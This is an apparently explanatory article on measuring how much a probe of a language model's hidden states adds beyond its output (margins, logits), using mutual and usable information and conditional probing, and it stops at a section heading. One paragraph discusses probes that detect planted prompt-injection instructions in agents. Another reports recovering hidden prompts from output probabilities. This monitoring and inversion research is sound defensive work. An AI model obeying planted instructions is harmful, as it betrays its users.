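# How much of a probe's signal lies beyond a model's output

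## What is compared when a probe is set against a model's output?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the right answer to a question, from the numbers a neural network produces internally while it runs. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to study what individual layers contribute, and also recommended them for finding problems that might not show up in a network's prediction error. Researchers now use probes widely on language models, which predict the next piece of a text from everything before it.

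In a typical result, a language model gets a question wrong and a probe on its internals gets the same question right. To conclude from this that the network holds an answer it fails to give, we need to compare the probe with the model's full output, which contains much more than the word that appears on the screen.

### One question on its way through a model

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave small language models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, asked whether the conclusion follows, and told the models to reply only YES or NO.

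Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, a list of typically a thousand or more numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in material from earlier positions in the text, and a second step transforms every position separately. The layer adds its result to the vector already there:

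h(next layer) = h(this layer) + what the layer adds

A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. A 200-token question in a 28-layer network therefore gives 5,600 hidden states.

Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the last position of the prompt can draw on the whole question. The network predicts the first token of its reply from that position. The vector there, after the last layer and a rescaling step, is called the final state. The network multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, or readout, to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The program that runs the model then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

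For a yes/no question, two logits matter most, and their difference has a name:

margin = logit of YES − logit of NO

Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final state, so the margin between the YES and NO logits is also a weighted sum of those numbers. Each of the margin's weights is the readout's weight for YES minus its weight for NO. If the program can output only these two words (forced choice), it outputs YES exactly when the margin is above zero.

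### Training a probe and testing it

A linear probe has almost the same form as the margin. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, adds an offset, and squeezes the result into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, and b is the offset. The margin's weights come from the network's own training, and its threshold is zero. A researcher fits the probe's weights and offset to examples with known answers, and can attach the probe to any layer.

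To train a probe, researchers run the model on hundreds or thousands of labelled questions, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and adjust w and b until the probe's probabilities fit the labels. In most studies, they also put the inputs on a common scale and penalise large weights. They keep the probe linear because a more powerful classifier might learn to solve the task by itself.

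Even a linear probe has thousands of weights, enough to fit chance patterns in a small sample. Its score therefore counts only on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training, and these must be chosen with care. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the states a model passes through while it writes out its reasoning. States from the same chain of reasoning are very similar, so the study splits its data by question and tests each fifth of the questions with a probe trained on the other four fifths. Villuri and colleagues had 30 logical structures, each worded in 20 subject areas. They trained on 29 structures, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, because trying every layer on the test data and reporting the best one inflates the probe's score.

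A good score on held-out data shows that a property is decodable, meaning that this kind of probe can predict it from this hidden state. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that decodability does not show that the network uses the property.

### Three ways to score a predictor

Suppose a model answers six yes/no questions and a probe predicts the correct answers from the model's final states. The numbers are invented. The fourth column gives the model's probability of YES when YES and NO are the only answers allowed.

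| Question | Correct answer | Margin | Model's probability of YES | Probe's probability of YES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YES | 6 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| 2 | YES | 5 | 0.993 | 0.88 |
| 3 | NO | 4 | 0.982 | 0.73 |
| 4 | YES | 3.5 | 0.971 | 0.62 |
| 5 | NO | 2 | 0.881 | 0.27 |
| 6 | NO | 1 | 0.731 | 0.12 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. All six margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and is right on three of the six questions, or 50%. With a threshold of one half, the probe is wrong only on question 3, so its accuracy is 83%.

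AUC measures how well scores rank the questions, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question whose correct answer is YES scores higher than a randomly chosen question whose correct answer is NO, with a tie counting as half. The probe correctly orders eight of the nine such pairs in the table (question 4 wrongly scores below question 3), so its AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The emitted word is YES for every question, so every pair is a tie and its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

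AUC is especially useful when one class is rare. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* examines which hidden states produce the right answer when copied into a run without written reasoning. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, an average of 17% do. A classifier that always predicted failure would be about 83% accurate on such data, but its AUC would be 0.5.

Log loss evaluates the probabilities themselves. It is the average over questions of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer, measured in nats. The probe gave the correct answer 0.95 on question 1, a loss of 0.05 nats, but only 0.27 on question 3, a loss of 1.31. Its average loss is 0.40. A predictor that always answered "one half" would average 0.69. The model's own probabilities do worse, averaging 1.25, because they are so confident of YES on the three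 questions where the answer is NO. Yet the margin has the same AUC as the probe, 0.89, so a score can rank the questions well and still give badly wrong probabilities.

### The output, from narrow to wide

The two AUCs agree because the probe in the table is the margin minus 3, passed through σ. On question 1, for instance, the margin is 6, so the probe gives σ(6 − 3) = 0.95. Anyone with the margins, and some other labelled questions to learn the shift from, could reproduce the last column without looking inside the network. So the probe beats the emitted word by 83% to 50% but adds no information beyond the margin.

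Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested, answered YES to all 1,200 questions in a set where half the conclusions were valid, so its emitted word had an AUC of 0.5. A probe on its eighteenth layer reached 0.964, and the margin, which needs no training, reached 0.887. The probe's AUC was therefore 0.46 higher than the emitted word's, but less than 0.08 higher than the margin's.

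Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an even simpler hypothetical case. One candidate's logit is always 0, and the other's is −2 or −1, depending on the correct answer. The model always emits the first candidate, so its answer carries no information about which answer is correct, but the correct answer can be read exactly from the second logit.

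How much a probe adds depends on which part of the model's output it is compared with. We call that part the output view. An output baseline predicts the same property as the probe from the output view alone. It should be trained on the same examples as the probe and built with the same care.

The narrowest view of a model's output is the text it emits. A one-word YES or NO reply amounts to a single bit, but free-form replies can contain neither word. This happened in 113 of 1,200 cases with Qwen3-8B, a larger model in the same tests. Longer answers also carry visible clues such as length and format.

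The margin holds more information than the written answer because it includes how far one answer leads the other. Candidate logits hold more still, since they keep each answer's score separately, and a single margin can't cover more than two possible answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha used texts that assign tasks to names and then asked for the task of one name. Their comparison of probe and output had 25 possible tasks, and so 25 candidate logits. The correct task could rank second or tenth among them without appearing in the model's written answer.

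Top-k logits also cover tokens that are not answers to the question. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, and asked whether a certain object was present. They read as few as two logits, those for "yes" and "no", and as many as several hundred. In most of their tests, the top-k logits are those of a fixed set of tokens, the ones whose logits rose highest at any point in the training data. Many commercial interfaces instead expose the 20 highest logits for each question, so the tokens change from one question to the next. To imitate these interfaces, the researchers kept the 20 highest logits per question and set every other logit to the lowest of those 20.

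The most complete output to compare a probe against is the full list of logits, one for each token in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Each logit gives a linear equation in the entries of the final hidden state, and there are usually far more equations than unknowns, so in principle the full list nearly always determines that state exactly. Earlier hidden states can still contain information that the final state has lost.

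The choice of view can reverse a result. In the image tests, linear probes predicted the colour of the object in question from eight possibilities. For the model Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe given only the "yes" and "no" logits was right 14% of the time, close to the 12% expected by chance. Accuracy rose to at most 48% with the imitation of a commercial interface, and to 85% with a fixed set of fewer than a hundred logits, the same as from the best hidden state. The colour is therefore almost entirely beyond the output when the view is the two logits, but these probes show no sign that it is beyond the wider set. Any figure for the share beyond the output also depends on the view, because it divides the information the hidden state adds to that view by the information the two together give about the property.

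Two other tools recur in later studies, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final rescaling and readout to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tuned lens, which first passes the hidden state through a linear map plus an offset, trained separately for each layer to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Both tools produce token scores, but they need access to the hidden states, so neither counts as an output view.

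### What depends on the comparison

It has become common to claim that models know more than they show, often with a probe score as evidence. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to behaviour, trains probes to tell correct from incorrect answers and describes the resulting score as a measure of knowledge "independent of the model's final output". The score is independent in the sense that the probe takes no logits as input, but the logits may still contain the same knowledge. If they do, the model may fail to answer correctly because a threshold is badly placed. That is a different finding from knowledge never reaching the output, and it requires a different fix.

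The case for monitoring a model's internals has the same structure. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains linear probes to detect whether an AI agent has read planted instructions, for example in a web page or an email, before the agent produces the first token of its reply. Such an early alarm is valuable, but the forward pass that produces those hidden states also produces the logits for the first token, and a developer has both. For the developer, the probe is worth adding if it catches attacks that a detector with access to those logits would miss. An outside auditor who receives only text has a weaker baseline, so the same probe could add much more.

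A company may withhold its model's hidden states to keep details of users' inputs private, but this works only if those details can't be recovered from the output it publishes. Fedzechkina and colleagues used only 20 logits per question and still recovered, at rates above chance, many details that the question had not asked about. In some tests, they needed as few as 100 queries.

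## What does it mean for information to lie beyond the output?

A company that publishes a model's logits but withholds its hidden states would want to know what information the hidden states contain that the logits do not. A single probe's score cannot settle this, because another probe might score differently. Information theory provides a definition that doesn't depend on a probe, but it has a serious weakness, so most researchers use definitions that do.

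### Entropy and mutual information

Let Z be the property in question, such as the correct answer. Its entropy measures how uncertain Z is before we look at anything:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z)

The sum runs over the possible values of Z. Entropy is also the lowest average log loss a predictor can reach given only how common each value is. For a yes/no property with both answers equally common, it is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the loss from always predicting a probability of one half. For 25 equally likely tasks, it is ln 25, or 3.22 nats.

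The conditional entropy H(Z|R) is the lowest average log loss of any predictor that receives R, however complicated the predictor. The mutual information between Z and R is the reduction that R brings:

I(Z;R) = H(Z) − H(Z|R)

If someone already has S, learning R further reduces their uncertainty about Z by the conditional mutual information, I(Z;R|S) = H(Z|S) − H(Z|R,S). It is never negative, since a predictor can always ignore R.

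### Splitting the state's information in two

Now let R be the final state and S the output view. The chain rule of information theory splits what the two give together into what S gives and what R then adds:

I(Z;R,S) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;R|S)

This follows from the definitions: write out the right-hand side in entropies and the two H(Z|S) terms cancel. The network computes S from R and from nothing else, so anyone who has R gains nothing from also receiving S. The left-hand side is therefore just I(Z;R), and

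I(Z;R) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;R|S)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so I(Z;S) is at most I(Z;R). This is the data-processing inequality, which means that no calculation on R can increase the information about Z. It still holds when the program draws the emitted token at random, because the draw depends on Z only through the logits.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) derived the same identity for a different comparison in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They asked how much information a vector for a word in its sentence adds to the word alone, and called the difference the gain. If we replace their function, which removes the rest of the sentence, with the readout, the gain becomes I(Z;R|S).

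The share beyond the output is that term as a fraction of the whole:

share = I(Z;R|S) / I(Z;R)

The share runs from 0 to 1 and is undefined if the state contains no information about Z. Suppose an object has one of four equally likely colours, the final state fixes the colour, and the output view only separates red or orange from blue or green. The state contains ln 4 = 1.386 nats of information about the colour and the view contains ln 2 = 0.693, so the share is one half.

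### One network, two answers

Ravulapalli and Chadha's two-candidate case produces both extreme values of the share. The label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final state R equals Z. The two logits are 0 and Z − 2, so the model always chooses class 0.

If the view is the top choice, S never varies, so I(Z;S) = 0. The state gives the full 0.693 nats, so the share is 1. If the view is the pair of logits, the second logit determines the label, so H(Z|S) = 0 and the share is 0. The share is also 0 if the view is only the model's confidence, because softmax gives class 0 a probability of 0.88 when the label is 0 and 0.73 when it is 1, which is enough to recover every label.

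The case also shows why a probe's success on a model's errors is weak evidence of lost information. This model errs exactly when the label is 1. On those trials a probe of the state is right every time and the model never is, which looks like the widest possible gap. A decoder of the logits is right every time too. (So is a constant guess of 1, since all the errors share that label.) In general,

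H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|top choice)

Comparing a probe with the top choice covers both steps, but only the first, from R to S, concerns information missing from the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha base a test on this distinction. If the candidate logits keep all the state's information about Z, then the best possible decoder of the logits has the same expected log loss as the best possible decoder of the state.

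### Widening the view to all the logits

When one view of the output can be computed from another, the share of the probe's signal that lies beyond the fuller view is never the larger of the two. The top choice can be computed from the candidate logits, which are part of the full list of logits, so the share falls or stays the same at each step from the top choice to the full list. Some views cannot be ordered this way. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, used one view that includes the length of the logit vector and another that consists of the sorted class probabilities. Adding a constant to every logit changes the length but not the probabilities, so the length cannot be computed from the probabilities. The sorted list also omits which class each probability belongs to. The shares for such views measure different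 things, and there is no reason to expect them to fall in order.

At the wide end of the sequence, the share has a known value. The full list of logits is

logits = W R

where the readout W has one row per token and one column per entry of the final state. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, W has 50,257 rows and 768 columns. W has full column rank if every change to the state alters at least one logit. In that case we can solve for the state:

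R = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ logits

The logits then determine the state, just as the state determines the logits, so H(Z|S) equals H(Z|R) and the share is zero in principle for every property Z. This argument fails when we observe less of the output. The margin between YES and NO depends on a single direction in the state, so a change at right angles to that direction does not affect the margin. Twenty-five candidate logits give 25 equations for a thousand or more unknowns, which is too few to determine the state.

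*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small fraction of the full list of next-token probabilities can be enough to recover a model's final hidden state. Softmax removes any constant added to all the logits, but the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is still a weighted sum of the state's entries. D + 1 suitable probabilities are therefore enough to recover a state with D entries, up to a fixed linear map. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the paper estimates this number at around 4,600, out of a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. The researchers also trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from these smaller sets of probabilities. It recovered 24% of test prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word when given the probabilities from a single step, and 51% when given 64 steps.

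Some directions in the state barely affect the logits. A singular value decomposition of W gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how far the logits move when the state moves one unit in that direction. In GPT-2, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that these values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of the 768 directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that the weakest directions account for a substantial part of the hidden state's length but have little direct effect on the next token.

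If a property shifts the state by one unit along a direction with a singular value of 0.001, and the change is spread evenly over 50,257 logits, each logit changes by about four millionths. That is far below the rounding error of the number formats in which large models usually run. The formula for R recovers the shift in exact arithmetic, but a real decoder would probably miss it. Nazir and colleagues met a milder form of this problem. Their method worked better with D + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with the first D tokens of the vocabulary, probably because some of those first tokens have nearly dependent rows in W. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that weak directions can still matter, and count for more than their size suggests.

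The same study describes information that cannot be recovered from any set of logits. The last rescaling step divides the vector by its own scale before the readout acts on it, so a property that shows up only in the vector's overall length before that step never reaches the logits. This does not affect the argument above, because the final state, as defined here, comes after the rescaling.

### States from earlier layers

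Let h be the state at the last position in a middle layer. Later layers also use states from other positions, so the network does not compute S from h alone.

The view may therefore contain information about Z that h lacks. When Ravulapalli and Chadha's prompts ask for the task of one name, the state at the last position may contain nothing about that task until attention has fetched it, while the logits at the end of the same run do. I(Z;h) is then the wrong total to divide by, and the general formula uses what the state and the view give together:

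share = I(Z;h|S) / I(Z;h,S)

For the final state, I(Z;R,S) equals I(Z;R), and this reduces to the earlier formula.

A method called partial information decomposition shows what the numerator counts. It splits what two sources give about a property into four parts, none of them negative: a part unique to each source, a redundant part that either source supplies, and a synergistic part that appears only when both are present. For h and S,

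I(Z;h) = unique to h + redundant

I(Z;S) = unique to S + redundant

I(Z;h,S) = unique to h + unique to S + redundant + synergistic

Subtracting the second line from the third gives

I(Z;h|S) = unique to h + synergistic

Conditioning on the output therefore excludes all redundant information but includes all synergy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives an example that separates the parts. The property consists of three independent fair coin flips. One source, which can stand for the hidden state, holds the first flip, the second flip, and a copy of the third that is reversed whenever a separate random bit is 1. The other source, which can stand for the output view, holds the second flip and that random bit.

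| Part of the property | Where it is | Type | Counted as beyond the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flip | State only | Unique to the state | Yes |
| Second flip | State and view | Redundant | No |
| Third flip | Recoverable only from both together | Synergistic | Yes |

Each flip carries one bit, or 0.693 nats, so the share is 2/3. The simpler denominator is the information the state gives on its own, which here is two bits, the first flip and the second. Dividing by it would give a share of 1, which would imply that the view contains nothing about the property, even though it contains the whole second flip.

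Synergy can arise naturally in a language model. Suppose half of a set of prompts ask whether a conclusion follows and the other half ask whether it fails to follow, half the conclusions in each group are valid, and the model answers every prompt correctly. Let Z be whether the conclusion follows. The model's YES or NO gives no information about Z unless the phrasing is known. An early hidden state might reflect only the phrasing, which gives no information about Z by itself either. Together, the output and the hidden state determine Z. The share is then 1, even though a probe on that hidden state alone would do no better than chance. A large share for an early state therefore doesn't mean that the state itself encodes Z.

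For the final state, the numerator contains only information unique to the state. In this case, I(Z;R,S) equals I(Z;R), so subtracting the first of the three equations from the third shows that "unique to S" and "synergistic" add up to zero. Since neither can be negative, both are zero.

For other states, how much of the numerator is synergy depends on how one of the parts is defined. Mutual information gives three equations for four unknown parts, so it does not fix the split. Defining one part determines the others, as Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) note in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, which compares a network's states before and after training meant to remove particular data. Halder and colleagues define the unique part, following a 2014 proposal by Bertschinger and colleagues. They consider every joint distribution that preserves each source's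 relation to the property, while letting the relation between the two sources vary. The unique information is the smallest value of I(Z;h|S) among these distributions. The share does not depend on this definition, because it uses only the sum.

### The trouble with unlimited decoders

All of these quantities assume a perfect decoder, for which almost no information is lost. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard language models with randomly initialised weights, two different prompts lead to different states at the last position with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this. It also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts with the same state. A network cut off after an earlier layer is a shorter network of the same kind, so the same reasoning applies to earlier layers.

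This weakens part of the case for treating earlier layers differently, because a decoder with unlimited computation could work out the prompt from h, run the network again, and obtain the logits. The argument doesn't apply to a state from an earlier position, which depends only on the text up to that point and can't reveal what comes later. At the last position, however, an early-layer state differs from the final one in how much work the decoder must do. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) puts it, "the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently". Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm needs the states at every position, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the last state to future work.

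Narrow output views have the same problem. The margin is a weighted sum of the final state's entries, and if the weights are random, two different states have different margins with probability one. In exact arithmetic, the margin alone could therefore identify the entire prompt, and the share beyond the margin would be zero for any property the prompt determines. Only views with few possible values, such as the emitted word, would leave anything out. Computers' limited precision prevents this extreme result, but a measure of information that depends on the millionth decimal place is not much use for comparing a probe with an output.

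Pimentel and colleagues accepted the mutual-information view. The expected log loss of any probe is at least H(Z|R), so H(Z) minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They concluded that researchers should use the best-performing probe available, however complex, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple. They also proved that if different sentences produce different states in BERT, a language model from Google, those states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. On this view, testing whether the states contain grammatical information is pointless because the answer is already known. They suggested that future work should instead define what it means for information to be easy to extract.

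Their measurements support this. They compared how well BERT's states and fastText vectors predict parts of speech in eleven languages. A word's fastText vector is the same in every sentence, so in theory BERT's states can't contain less information than these vectors. But in six of the languages the fitted estimates were lower for BERT, by 0.06 bits in Basque for example, because a probe trained on limited data doesn't find all the information in the states.

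In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) drew the opposite lesson from the same proof, that the purpose of probing is not to estimate mutual information. They point out that a code assigning each sentence its own arbitrary integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's states do. Hewitt illustrates this in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* with imaginary boxes that receive hard logic puzzles. One box returns a serial number for each puzzle. Another returns the solution, but with the nonsense words "blep" and "fren" in place of 1 and 0. Neither output has more mutual information with the solution than the puzzle does. But anyone who learns what the two words stand for can read the solution from the second box's output, while someone given the serial number still has to solve the puzzle.

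### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already turned this intuition into a definition. Choose a family V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear probes. The family must include predictors that ignore their input. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(Z|h), is the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach from h. Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction:

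I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is the family of linear probes, it can be much smaller.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, a reader could learn as much from the encrypted text as from the plain text, so both have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But a program that processes ordinary language can extract almost nothing from the encrypted version and a great deal from the decrypted one. Decryption therefore increases the usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase the mutual information. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information, but the computation only makes information already in the encrypted text easier to use. A network's layers can do the same, so a property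 may be easier to read from a late layer than from an early one or from the prompt.

Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to information beyond a baseline, and their procedure for estimating it is conditional probing. With an output view as the baseline,

I_V(h → Z | S) = H_V(Z|S) − H_V(Z|S,h)

Dividing this by the usable information in h and S together gives a usable version of the share. This version tests whether a given kind of probe can get more information about a property with the hidden state than without it, rather than whether the output still contains the property.

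The two versions agree when a linear probe has unlimited data and no limit on its weights. The formula that recovers R from the full logits is linear, so a linear probe on the logits can reproduce any linear probe on the final state. Under those conditions, the usable share is also zero. But to read a direction with a singular value of 0.001, the probe on the logits must magnify it a thousandfold. Most studies penalise large weights, so this information can appear to be missing from the logits.

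### When usable information misleads

An example by Liang and colleagues shows that the two versions can also disagree completely. The output O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an internal signal is its square, R = O². The label Z is 1 with probability σ(O²), which is 0.731 when O is −1 or 1, and 0.5 when O is 0. Because R can be computed from O, it adds no information about Z once O is known, so I(Z;R|O) = 0.

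A linear probe on the output alone has the form σ(aO + b). Its prediction can only rise, fall or stay flat as O increases, whereas the label's probability is high at both ends and low in the middle. Because the two ends are symmetrical, the best such probe has a = 0 and always predicts the label's average, 0.654. Its expected log loss is 0.6449 nats. A linear probe that also receives R can use σ(R), the exact probability, which lowers the loss to 0.6192 nats. The gain from the internal signal is about 0.0257 nats.

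That gain equals I(Z;O), all the information the output has about the label. The linear probe on O extracts none of it, so the usable share beyond the output is 1, although the true share is 0. More data wouldn't close this gap, and neither would adding a column of zeros to the first probe's input so that both probes have the same number of weights.

Something like this could easily happen with a yes/no model. Suppose Z is whether the model's answer is correct, and the model is more often correct when its margin is far from zero in either direction. A linear probe on the signed margin would miss this pattern. If the hidden state had a direction for the size of the margin, it would seem to contain information about the model's errors that the output lacks. But the same information can be computed from the output by taking the absolute value of the margin.

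The internal signal can produce a gain without exactly copying anything in the output. Liang and colleagues added random noise to R, drawn uniformly between −δ and δ and unrelated to the label. The signal still adds no information beyond O, yet the gain is 0.0190 nats at δ = 0.5 and 0.0038 at δ = 2. Giving the output-only probe O² along with O lets it use the output better. Its loss also falls to 0.6192, and the gain from the noiseless signal disappears.

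## How is the part beyond the output measured?

The usable share depends on the lowest losses that a family of probes could reach. Researchers can only estimate these losses, by fitting probes to a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples and scoring them on other examples. They use several methods, which don't all measure the same thing.

### Subtracting a baseline or supplying it

Baselined probing trains one probe on a hidden state R, from any layer, and another on a baseline B. It scores both on held-out data and subtracts:

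baselined gain = Perf(R) − Perf(B)

Perf can be any score for which higher is better. If it is the negative of the log loss, the result estimates the usable information in R minus the usable information in B. Anything B has and R lacks therefore lowers the result. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a state that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open. Most words are not ambiguous, so the probe on R does worse than a probe on the word alone, and the result is negative even though R contains exactly the information the word lacks.

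Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes:

1. Train a probe on B alone. (Hewitt and colleagues fill the place of the state with zeros, so that both probes take inputs of the same length.)
2. Train a second probe of the same kind on R and B joined into one vector.
3. Subtract the first probe's held-out performance from the second's.

conditional gain = Perf([R;B]) − Perf(B)

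With log loss, the conditional gain estimates the usable information that R adds to B, which is the numerator of the usable share. For the best probes in a family, the conditional gain is never smaller than the baselined gain, because a probe that receives both R and B can always ignore B and do as well as a probe that receives only R.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the two procedures on ELMo and RoBERTa-base, language models from 2018 and 2019. Their linear probes predicted five properties: coarse and fine parts of speech, a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, named entities, and a sentence's sentiment. The baseline was word identity, represented by the vector each model assigns to a word before using any context.

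For coarse parts of speech in ELMo, the baselined gain fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. The conditional gain fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word itself could supply. In RoBERTa, baselined probing suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers, but the part that word identity can't supply persisted into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the trends for named entities and sentiment. In ELMo's first contextual layer, the conditional gain for sentiment was 0.17 bits, slightly below the baselined gain of 0.18. With the best probes, the conditional gain could not be the lower of the two, so the difference gives an idea of the fitting error in such figures.

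Conditioning on word identity, which is an input to the network, measures what context adds to the word, while conditioning on an output view measures what the state contains that the output lacks. If R is the final state, a perfect decoder that has R gains nothing from B, so the two procedures estimate the same quantity. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that logits are a linear projection of the final state, so the same is true of linear probes when the view consists of logits. For earlier states, or for views such as the text of a long answer, the procedures can differ even in the sign of the gain.

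Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, predicted whether a model's answer contained an error. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either recalled the identifiers of known security weaknesses and attack techniques or answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The baseline combined the answer, its format, token scores, agreement between repeated samples, and the prompt. All figures in the table are AUCs or differences between AUCs.

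| Model and task | Baseline | State alone | Both | Baselined gain | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | −0.0451 | +0.0016 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | −0.0564 | +0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | +0.0094 | +0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | +0.0451 | +0.0596 |

On the recall task, the hidden states add very little, though baselined probing would suggest that they add nothing. Because the baseline also includes the prompt, these gains are what the states add beyond the output and prompt combined.

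The main weakness of conditional probing is that the second probe has thousands more inputs to fit. In theory extra inputs can't hurt, but in practice they do. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent and predicted whether the result of one software call would feed into a later one. Five numbers describing the order of the calls gave an AUC of 0.792, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.869. Adding states from a copy of the network with random weights lowered it to 0.738. (Call order is not an output view, so the gain of 0.077 says nothing about the logits.)

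Li and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting a separate predictor to each source of information and then training a small model on the predictors' scores, so the hidden state enters the final comparison as a single number. They also check that the combined baseline is not clearly worse than any of its components. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which predicts when a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems, shows why that check matters. Adding hidden states to a combined baseline raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.772, but a predictor that used only the entropy of the model's output reached 0.727. The gain is about a third smaller when measured against the entropy predictor. The study had only 135 families of problems, and the 95% interval for the gain over the combined baseline, −0.001 to 0.137, includes zero.

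The gain also depends on the type of probe and how much of the output the baseline includes. For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, Li and colleagues found a gain of 0.0289 with a linear probe but only 0.0045 with a small neural network. For Llama, which tends to explain its choices, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 when the baseline included the full response as well as the chosen option. A gain can also appear when the internal state adds no information, as in Liang and colleagues' example where the state is the square of the output. Their conditional permutation test reassigns internal signals among the examples according to the signals' estimated relation to the output, then compares the original gain with the gains from the reassigned signals.

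Some studies do the reverse and test what the output adds to the hidden states. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) adds the probabilities of whole sentences to a probe that already has the hidden states, and finds little improvement. This suggests that the states already contain the information about grammar that the probabilities provide, but it does not show how much the states contain that the probabilities lack.

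### From two losses to a share

Suppose a yes/no property has two equally common values, so its entropy is 0.693 nats. Suppose also that a probe on the output view has a held-out loss of 0.45, and a probe on the output view and the hidden state together has a loss of 0.40.

information from the output view = 0.693 − 0.45 = 0.243 nats

information from both = 0.693 − 0.40 = 0.293 nats

added by the hidden state = 0.293 − 0.243 = 0.050 nats

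share beyond the output = 0.050 / 0.293 ≈ 17%

The denominator is 0.293 and not 0.693 because the other 0.40 nats are uncertainty that the probe could not resolve even with both inputs.

A share like this is sensitive to sampling error and equally to the quality of the output baseline. If the difference between the two probes' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across questions, a test set of 1,000 questions gives a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.08 nats for the gain. If a better decoder of the same output view lowered the baseline's loss from 0.45 to 0.42, and the combined loss stayed at 0.40, the share would fall to 7%.

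Medical statisticians use the same ratio to decide whether a new test is worth adding to what a doctor already knows. Harrell (2018), in *Statistically Efficient Ways to Quantify Added Predictive Value of New Measurements*, calls it the fraction of new information. He computes it from the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is the reduction in average log loss multiplied by twice the number of patients, a factor that cancels in the ratio. Among 2,258 patients with chest pain, the statistic for predicting coronary artery disease was 489.51 with age and sex, and 596.99 once cholesterol was added. The fraction of new information from cholesterol is 1 − 489.51/596.99, or 18%. Harrell fitted and scored his models on the same patients, which does little harm with 15 coefficients, but the losses for a probe with thousands of weights need to be measured on held-out data.

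### Why a gain in AUC is not a share

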